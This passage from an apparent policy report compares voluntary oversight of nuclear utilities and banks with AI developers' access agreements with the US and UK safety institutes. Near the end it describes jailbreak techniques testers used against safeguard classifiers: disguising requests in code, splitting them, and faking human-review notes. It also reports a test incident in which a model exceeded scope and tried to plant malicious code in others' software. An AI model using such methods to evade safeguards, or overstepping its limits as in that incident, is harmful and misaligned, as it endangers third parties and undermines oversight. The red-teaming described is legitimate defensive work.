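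While the plant was idle, INPO assembled a panel at the chief executive's request to advise the company on its recovery. Most of the panel's five members were executives from other utilities. But the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August 1987 without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. That month, INPO told a committee of the board that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO gave the plant another 5 in the autumn. When its team presented its criticisms of the plant and headquarters, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

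In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation into the sleeping. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, though he had no legal right to cite. After a long argument he got permission for one INPO manager to read the records at the company's headquarters. They were a seven-inch pile of interview notes with no written analysis. At least one interviewee described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described rubber-band fights, and operators throwing out a quality inspector and laughing about it afterwards. The company had admitted INPO's evaluators for years, but it resisted most strongly over these records, which were the most important.

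In January 1988, Pate wrote to the directors, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

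INPO deserves some credit for that. It had argued for months that the fault lay at headquarters, while the company blamed the plant. But when Pate wrote to the board, the plant had been shut for nine months, and the NRC would decide when it reopened. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed corporate management. The NRC could also punish individuals, and Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) set out the action its staff proposed against operators. The company paid a fine of $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) described as the largest in the NRC's history. The first reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the second until that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

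Afterwards the industry treated Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power, and plant performance later improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate its influence from the NRC's or from the financial incentive to keep plants running.

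INPO has also missed serious problems since. In 2002 workers discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO called this a defining moment and blamed a weak safety culture, which its evaluators were supposed to detect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. James Ellis, a former INPO president, told an audience at Stanford that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

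### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. After the financial crisis it decided that checking their capital and procedures was not enough, because executives could ignore even excellent procedures. It hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary supervisors, and described their method in a book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015).

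The reviewers begin with how people in the firm lead, make decisions and talk to each other. They then look for the causes of that behaviour, such as how a group treats dissent or a shared belief that growth matters most. A review might start from board minutes that record unanimous approval of a risky takeover. Suppose the survey then suggests that senior managers are reluctant to object to the chief executive's ideas. In interviews, two directors say they had doubts about the takeover but kept quiet. A psychologist who sits in on the next board meeting sees the chief executive answer every question addressed to the finance director. No single finding would prove much, so the reviewers look for a pattern that appears in several sources. A review of this kind might well have found that security staff at Larkfield had been overruled.

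Most of these steps rest on two statutes. The General Administrative Law Act gives Dutch supervisors of all kinds their powers to investigate. The Financial Supervision Act requires financial firms to run their business soundly and ethically, and sets out what the central bank can do if they don't.

| Step | What the reviewers do | Could a firm refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read minutes, strategy papers and earlier supervisory reports | No. Supervisors can demand business records and copy them. |
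| Survey | Ask managers or staff how people make decisions and whether they speak up | A firm has to give reasonable cooperation, but no power can make the answers honest. |
| Interviews | Question directors and managers about particular decisions | No, because supervisors can demand information. A person whom they question with a view to punishment may stay silent. |
| Observation | Sit in on meetings of the board or senior managers | Hardly. The law does not mention board meetings, but supervisors may enter business premises and demand reasonable cooperation. |
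| Analysis | Compare the evidence and identify patterns and their causes | The firm has nothing to refuse, since the supervisor does this work itself. |
| Feedback and follow-up | Present the pattern to the board, discuss remedies and check on progress | A firm can dispute the findings. If it is in breach of the law, the central bank can issue a binding instruction and impose penalties. |

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised the largest Dutch banks, using its own powers under EU law. Dutch supervisors work in its teams.

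The law lets a psychologist observe board meetings, but it is much less help in acting on the findings. No statute forbids a chief executive to dominate a meeting, so the central bank would struggle to convince a court that many of its findings amount to a breach. It has to persuade the board that the pattern of behaviour is real and dangerous. Directors may also behave better when a supervisor is watching, which is one reason to check the observations against documents and interviews. A fair objection is that officials who advise a board on its behaviour are beginning to manage the firm.

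The Dutch method depends on goodwill more than its legal basis suggests. But unlike an INPO member, a Dutch bank can't end the conversations if it dislikes them. It is hard to say whether the conversations have made banks safer, because supervisors keep individual findings secret and most published accounts come from the central bank.

### Britain's Banking Standards Board

British banks tried outside review without legal powers. In November 2013, after a parliamentary commission had investigated banking standards, the chairs of the seven largest banks and building societies asked Sir Richard Lambert, a former editor of the *Financial Times*, to consult on a new body. It was first called the Banking Standards Board and later became the Financial Services Culture Board, whose *The FSCB has now closed* (2023) gives this history and dates the body's work from April 2015. It was a non-profit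 with voluntary membership, and it could not fine a bank or order it to do anything.

The UK Banking Standards Board began with a pilot assessment of ten banks in 2015, as Mondaq's *UK Banking Standards Board Publishes First Annual Review Report* (2016) reported, and opened its membership at the start of 2016. That year 22 banks and building societies took part, and each firm's board received its own report, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Banking Standards Board Annual Review 2016/17* (2017). Only the results for the whole sector were made public.

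The assessment centred on an annual staff survey of about 36 questions. It drew 28,000 responses in 2016, 36,000 in 2017 and more than 72,000, from 26 firms, in 2018 (Banking Standards Board, 2019), then more than 81,000 from 29 firms in 2019 (Banking Standards Board, 2020). The questions stayed largely the same, so a bank could compare itself with others and with its own past. The organisation collected no names and promised staff that their employers would not see individual answers (Financial Services Culture Board, *FSCB Annual Survey Datasets User Guide*).

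In 2017 the Banking Standards Board also visited 11 of the 25 firms in the survey, where it held 87 focus groups with 761 employees and interviewed 71 senior executives and non-executive directors (Banking Standards Board, 2018). The chair and board of every participating firm answered written questions. Its assessment covered much the same ground as a Dutch review, except that it did not include watching firms' boards meet, and it reached far more staff.

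The answers don't suggest that employees were just pleasing their bosses. In 2019 only 66% said that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 70% believed that senior leaders meant what they said. Both figures had risen by eight percentage points since 2016, the largest change for any question, but the Banking Standards Board noted that most of the gain came in the first year. The reports may have contributed to the improvement. But a law that made named senior managers answerable for their part of a bank had also taken effect in March 2016, weeks before the first survey, and the figures don't show how much either contributed.

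In April 2021 the organisation became the Financial Services Culture Board and opened its membership to firms outside banking, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Inclusion across financial services* (2022) reported. On 24 January 2023 it announced that it would close, saying that it was solvent but could not be confident of enough income to fund its work through the year (Financial Services Culture Board, 2023). It did not blame any member, but Newsio's *Bank exodus sparks row with UK lending standards body* (2024) reported that major lenders had declined to continue funding it. Nobody had a duty to replace the money, and the organisation ceased operating in June 2023. Financial Planning Today's *Financial Services Culture Board to close* (2023) included a warm tribute to its work on measuring and changing culture.

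### Why the utilities stayed and the banks left

Consent gave reviewers extensive access to these organisations. Philadelphia Electric let in a team that recorded 431 problems at its plant. British banks let an outsider ask tens of thousands of employees whether their bosses were honest, then passed the results to their own boards. An inspector looking for breaches would probably not have heard as much. Anyone designing a review of culture at an AI developer has good reason to want the same openness.

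Nuclear utilities faced more pressure than British banks to act on what reviewers found. A utility that ignores INPO has to answer to its insurer, its regulator and executives from other utilities, whose own plants are at risk from its mistakes. Peach Bottom shows that even these pressures can fail for years if nobody applies them hard, and that a shutdown order can get a utility to act. A British bank that ignored its culture report had to answer for that only to its own directors, though regulators could still pursue it for misconduct.

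The two industries also have different incentives to cooperate. An accident at one nuclear plant can close others, and in the 1980s most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they could lend engineers to a struggling neighbour without helping a competitor. Banks also suffer when a scandal damages trust in the whole sector, but customers who leave one bank usually move to another. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, but a disaster involving one company's model could bring harsh restrictions on them all. They might therefore have some of the utilities' motive for policing each other, but be less willing to share what they know.

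A second British body, the Lending Standards Board, has since closed. It oversaw voluntary standards for how banks treated borrowers, including small businesses. In 2024 HSBC and Lloyds withdrew from its standards for business customers. Industry sources told reporters that membership had become unnecessary because it duplicated regulation, including a new duty to consumers that the financial regulator enforced. The board replied that many small firms would now be protected by neither the board nor the regulator. After the largest banks left, smaller ones found it harder to justify paying, and the board closed on 31 October 2025, according to Financial Institutions News' *LSB closes after 15 years of independent oversight in financial services* (2025).

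## The access agreements and what they cover, 2023 to 2025

Frontier AI developers agreed to outside testing, first in public pledges and then in signed memoranda with the American and British governments. They did so before any disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island accident, which led nuclear utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months later. The developers' commitments deal far more with their models than with how the companies are run.

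### The public pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The main commitment was to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm so that the company can fix its weaknesses. Testers from inside and outside each company would check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a weapon and whether it could copy itself. The companies would also publish a report on every significant new model and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff.

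The testing commitment covered only major public releases of models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day, which excluded models a company kept for its own research. It let companies choose their outside testers and gave no government body the right to be one. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September. Their version, quoted in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

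Governments became involved at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main developers on 2 November 2023 to discuss testing. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, spoke of a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" in evidence published by the UK Parliament. A week after the summit, MPs heard that Britain had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing" of models before deployment, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

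The agreed wording, in the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was weaker. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments recognised their increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. No company undertook to give a particular government a particular model by a particular date. Most of the leading developers were American, so this wording gave the US government the clearest role. Britain's best claim was on Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The statement preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used in its territory, but gave governments no right of access for that purpose.

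Sixteen companies, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

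The Seoul text also covered governance in more detail than the earlier pledges. The companies agreed to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign people and enough resources to the job. Where details were too sensitive to publish, they would share them with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government was that of the country where it had its headquarters, so the American developers had again made their most specific promise to Washington. The companies would also explain how outsiders took part, "if at all", in checking that they kept to their frameworks, so a company could meet that term by saying that no outsider did.

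In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Sixteen months later, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners worried Google DeepMind was failing to honour its commitments because of a new way of releasing models. Hersey also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrating on closer relationships with the testing bodies.

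### The dispute over early access in 2024

The British institute had trouble turning the Bletchley statement into access. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the companies wanted clearer terms. They asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which relayed the story. These questions were reasonable, since the institute was three months old and a developer that held back a finished model for an open-ended test could lose its lead to a competitor.

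The government replied that it would share findings with developers as appropriate. If it found risks, it "would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. The government did not say in its reply what would happen if a company launched anyway. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

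In April the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then its most capable model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" (quoted in the AI Safety Newsletter). The institute's first published test results, from exercises that same month, came from models already available to the public, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

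In a report at the end of May, the House of Commons committee asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release and those it had failed to obtain. It considered any refusal by a developer a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, and asked ministers to name any company that had refused and give its reasons. It also asked whether any developer had declined to make a change that the institute requested. The MPs qualified the Politico story with the words "if true". The government department responsible for the institute did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether the institute had tested all the models that the companies had agreed to provide (*Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

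It was hard to argue from the text of the Bletchley statement that the companies had breached it, because they had agreed only to collaborate, not to hand anything over. But ministers had told the public and Parliament that there was a deal. When a promise is this vague, each side can believe it has kept its word, and an outsider cannot tell which is right.

The government's formal reply came in January 2025, fourteen months after the landmark agreement and after a general election and a change of government. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, officials were still working to secure "access agreements" with developers for tests before and after release.

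In practice, access had improved well before then. Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, two months after Clark's remark. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American policy institute CEPA, later listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that had reached agreements with the UK institute and shared models before deployment, but it did not describe the terms.

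Ministers have remained reluctant to say which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July he told Parliament that the institute had received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). That list omits Meta and xAI, which had both taken part at Bletchley. They may have refused access, or the institute may not have asked for it.

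### The American memoranda of August 2024

The US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes three things that they were to make possible:

- The institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release.
- The institute and the company would do research together on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and on ways to reduce those risks.
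- The institute planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute.

This was a clear advance on the pledges, because each company now had a named government body to deal with and the agreements covered the time both before and after a release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* judged that the memoranda went deeper than the White House commitments for this reason. In April Clark had said pre-deployment testing was very hard to implement, but he now praised the US institute for its ability to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". The two statements are compatible, since his concern in April was about implementation and by August Anthropic had been through a test with the British.

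The British part of the arrangement rested on an April 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes. They would test models jointly and share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In June, before Anthropic had signed anything with Washington, the UK institute gave the US institute its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An American company that dealt with one institute therefore had to assume that the other might learn the first one's findings. The agreement also eased Britain's problem with the Bletchley wording, because the government with the strongest claim on American developers was now a partner.

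NIST announced the memoranda without publishing their terms. The announcement does not define a major new model or specify how long the institute would have before a release, which could determine whether a test finds anything. Access "prior to" public release might mean two weeks with a finished product or months with a model that the company is already using internally. The announcement also does not specify who may publish the results, whether the company has to respond to feedback, or how either side could end the arrangement. Nor does it state whether the memoranda are legally binding, although NIST described them as building on voluntary commitments. The institute and both companies had renegotiated the 2024 terms by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

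### The British memoranda of 2025

The British government, by contrast, published three memoranda with developers in full, but they are a different kind of document. Each is between a developer and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the institute but also had the job of attracting AI investment. Most of each text concerns economic growth and public services.

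Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the UK technology secretary signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. It covers online government services, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use AI at work. Only one paragraph mentions the institute, through which Anthropic and the department would "continue their research collaboration" to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks.

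In July OpenAI agreed to a similar document, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Its infrastructure section raises the possibility that OpenAI would take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres. Under a short final section on technical information, the parties "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute, set up a new programme for sharing such information, explore joint safety research and develop safeguards. They did not commit to any particular one of these steps.

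The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, is more definite. Google DeepMind would give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the two would exchange information on what the models can do, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". This last phrase may be the most interesting in the three documents for anyone who wants to supervise a whole company, because an obvious indicator would be how far a developer's own models are speeding up its research.

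On the same day, the institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described it as a way to share proprietary models, data and ideas, publish jointly and hold technical discussions. One project concerns methods for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. UK AISI's shorter notice, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, gives much the same account.

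The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the Google DeepMind memorandum uses nearly the same wording. "Without prejudice" means that any separate contract between the parties, such as a confidentiality agreement, stays in force. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have no end date. Google DeepMind's "will remain active for 36 months", until the end of 2028. None of the three has a termination clause, so a company can leave without giving notice.

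No company promises in these memoranda to hand over a model before release. Google DeepMind comes closest, but "priority" could mean before the public or only before other outside researchers. Yet Narayan says all three companies have been giving the institute their recent models early. That access must rest on something else, perhaps the access agreements the government told MPs it was negotiating, or a separate understanding for each model. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both mention an existing partnership with the institute but don't describe it. The documents Britain has published are therefore a poor guide to the terms of the testing.

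### The agreements term by term

In the table below, "provided" means the agreement's text or an official summary includes the term, even if only as an intention. "Absent" means the full text does not include it. "Unknown" means the announcements of the agreement do not make clear whether it includes the term.

| Term | US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | UK institute with Google DeepMind (research), December 2025 |
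|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Provided: major new models | Absent | Absent | Provided: "priority technical access" | Provided: proprietary models |
| Work on safeguards | Provided: joint research and feedback | Provided: joint work to reduce risks | Provided, as something the parties "may" do | Absent, apart from general safety research | Provided: research on monitoring models' reasoning |
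| Timing of access | Provided: before and after release. Length unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| Confidentiality | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from data protection law | Unknown |
| Publication of results | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Provided: joint reports |
| Internal documents | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from technical information | Unknown, though the parties share "data and ideas" |
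| Interviews with staff | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown, though the teams hold technical discussions |
| Board matters | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| Duty to remedy faults | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| Exit | Unknown | Absent, and no end date | Absent, and no end date | Absent, but a 36-month term | Unknown |

In February 2024, the companies asked two questions, one about timing and one about remedies. The published British memoranda answer neither, and the American announcement only partly answers the one about timing. The institutes and the companies may well have settled both in private, since it is hard to see how they could plan a test without agreeing on dates. If so, neither Parliament nor Congress can compare one company's terms with another's.

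The rows on documents, interviews and boards matter most for continuing supervision, and none of them contains a clear "provided". The absence of a term does not prevent a developer from voluntarily showing the institute a board paper, just as British banks sent the Bank of England quarterly returns after the crisis of 1974 although no law required them to. But an institute official who asked for a board paper could not cite any published text in support, and the company could refuse without breaking its word. The Seoul pledge on governance adds little support, because the companies promised only to have governance frameworks and to publish an account of how they carry them out. Anything beyond that would go to their home governments, as appropriate.

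### What an agreement does without binding anyone

Documents with no legal force can still have effects. Anthropic has reported that the British government chose it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and that the work builds on the memorandum of February 2025. The pledges also gave politicians a standard for judging companies. When MPs wrote of a "contravention" in May 2024, they were accusing companies of breaking a promise that no court would have enforced. A company that wants government business has reason to care about such an accusation.

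The agreements' effect on testing is harder to establish, because cooperation often began before they were signed. Google DeepMind says that it has worked with the UK institute on testing since the institute began in November 2023, two years before the memorandum containing the phrase "priority technical access". Anthropic gave the UK institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it signed a memorandum with either government. Signing may still have helped this cooperation continue through changes of staff and government, because new leaders on either side would have had to decide to end it.

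Developers have less to lose by leaving the published agreements than firms had under earlier attempts at supervision by consent. An investment bank that left the SEC's programme would have lost its lighter capital rules, and a utility that left INPO would have risked its insurance. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, participation will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. This clause protects fair competition, and the government would have found it hard to leave out, but it also removes one of the few rewards the government could have offered for staying in.

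Concern for its reputation could still keep a company in an agreement, but only if others find out what it has done, as the utilities' chief executives did at INPO's annual meeting. The British government won't say which developers give its institute early access to a given model, so a company could stop giving access for one or more releases and its customers and competitors might never know. Ministers presumably keep this secret so that companies will stay candid, but the secrecy removes most of the embarrassment that would otherwise discourage a company from leaving.

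## What the institutes did with their access, 2024 to 2026

British ministers rarely say which models the UK institute has tested, but both institutes and several developers have published accounts of their work together. There is good evidence that the institutes and developers were in contact between releases (continuity) and that companies changed products because of what testers found (influence). There is very little evidence that officials learned about a company's decisions, incentives or staff (reach).

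### Two joint tests in late 2024

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions "a limited period" of access but doesn't give the number of days. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes shared their findings with each company before release and published them four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's.

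Each institute ran its own tests. In some, the model answered questions, and in others it had to complete a task step by step with software tools. Scientists also watched the models at work. The institutes compared each new model with several older ones, and the table gives the best score among the older models.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
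| US: cybersecurity challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model (100% is the best that humans managed) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the gaps are small, and the institutes warned that these might fall within the margin of error. In biology, the US institute found both models roughly as good as the older models. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

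OpenAI gave the testers a version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers found ways to help it recover from its errors, but they cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher. A faulty version can look less dangerous than the one customers will get, and testers with limited time can only partly correct for that.

The institutes also tried jailbreaks on Claude, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute added some of its own and got past the safeguards routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway. That decision is easier to defend because researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' systems and the new model was only modestly more capable than those already on sale. The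 institutes published no opinion on whether either company should release its model, and nothing about how the company had made that decision.

### Repairs in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. By then that work involved much more than short pre-release tests.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the US institute's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The institute had early access to learn how the system worked, and attacked it after its release in July. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites. The testers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless, but then found a combined attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed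 the problem within one business day.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, while others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain the software that monitors for misuse.

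Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers got harmful requests through by disguising them in code, breaking them into harmless-looking pieces, and adding false notes that a human had reviewed the text. Anthropic patched the weakness that let the false notes work. Another jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than only blocking that attack. The company was in touch with the testers every day during critical phases.

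Both companies say the work succeeded because the testers had deep access and continued testing for months. They supplied versions of their models without safeguards, so that testers could see what a model could do before trying to bypass its safeguards. They also supplied unfinished safeguards and explained how these worked. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic provided a record of known vulnerabilities and let testers see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can achieve more than single tests before a release.

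Britain's 2025 memoranda with the two companies do not mention internal documents, yet both companies handed some over. People who believe that companies are more candid when access is voluntary can fairly cite this, especially Anthropic's sharing of a record of known vulnerabilities.

However, nearly all of this detail comes from the companies. In their notices that month, the AI Security Institute and the US institute listed no weaknesses and referred readers to the companies' accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the US institute with "concrete security improvements", so the officials evidently agreed with the general picture. But OpenAI wrote only that it had triaged the British reports and that some led to fixes, so an outsider cannot tell whether any serious weakness remained.

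Safeguards improved. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. It described this as an improvement of about 40-fold, though the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The institutes can't take all the credit, since OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing in its wider programme and Anthropic also takes reports from the public through bug bounties. In February 2026 the UK institute published an automated technique for breaking even the best-defended systems.

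### Testing in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute continued to test the companies' newest models. Its listed publications include work on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In some of this work it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a danger mainly when developers use the models for their own research. The US institute had also tested models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

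From May 2026 the UK institute tracked the same properties in successive models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. The models included Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The institute had tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off, according to a Chinese news summary of the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The newest model in the study appears only under the code name Derwent, and the institute has not disclosed who developed it.

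A bank supervisor also measures the same things repeatedly and looks for deterioration. This series is closer to bank supervision than the 2024 tests were, because it can reveal a trend that no single test would. But the institute is still examining models, and it can extend the series only when a company provides a new model.

### An accident and a skipped test

In July 2026 the UK institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that someone else maintained. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute had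 deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off.

The institute published a report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and worked on how it makes decisions about risk. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of why the model behaved as it did.

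This sequence of an incident, a pause, specific remedies and a public update is the most complete example of follow-up in the record, but the institute was correcting itself. A bank supervisor investigating an accident would have asked who approved the arrangements and what they knew. Because the arrangements here were largely the institute's own, its inquiry gave it little reason to examine Anthropic's management.

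The incident may still have affected Anthropic's view of its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The institute's report was presumably among them, but Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Anthropic released the new model despite the higher rating.

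Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before releasing it. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it but had given access to similar American organisations, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, Jones (2026) noted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. In July, ministers had told Parliament that the institute was receiving early access to Anthropic's recent core models.

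There are several possible reasons. In June the American government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using the previous version, and Anthropic said it was working with that government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. If the American government decided who got access, Anthropic's goodwill towards the British would have made no difference. The institute's pause may also have made it difficult to test a powerful hacking model. The pause can't be the whole explanation, though, because at about the same time the institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put in its "critical" category for cybersecurity.

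The institute could presumably have tried Fable 5.1, which was on general release and is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. But those safeguards block many of the dangerous tasks that testers most want to measure, so they need the developer's help to see what the model could do without the safeguards.

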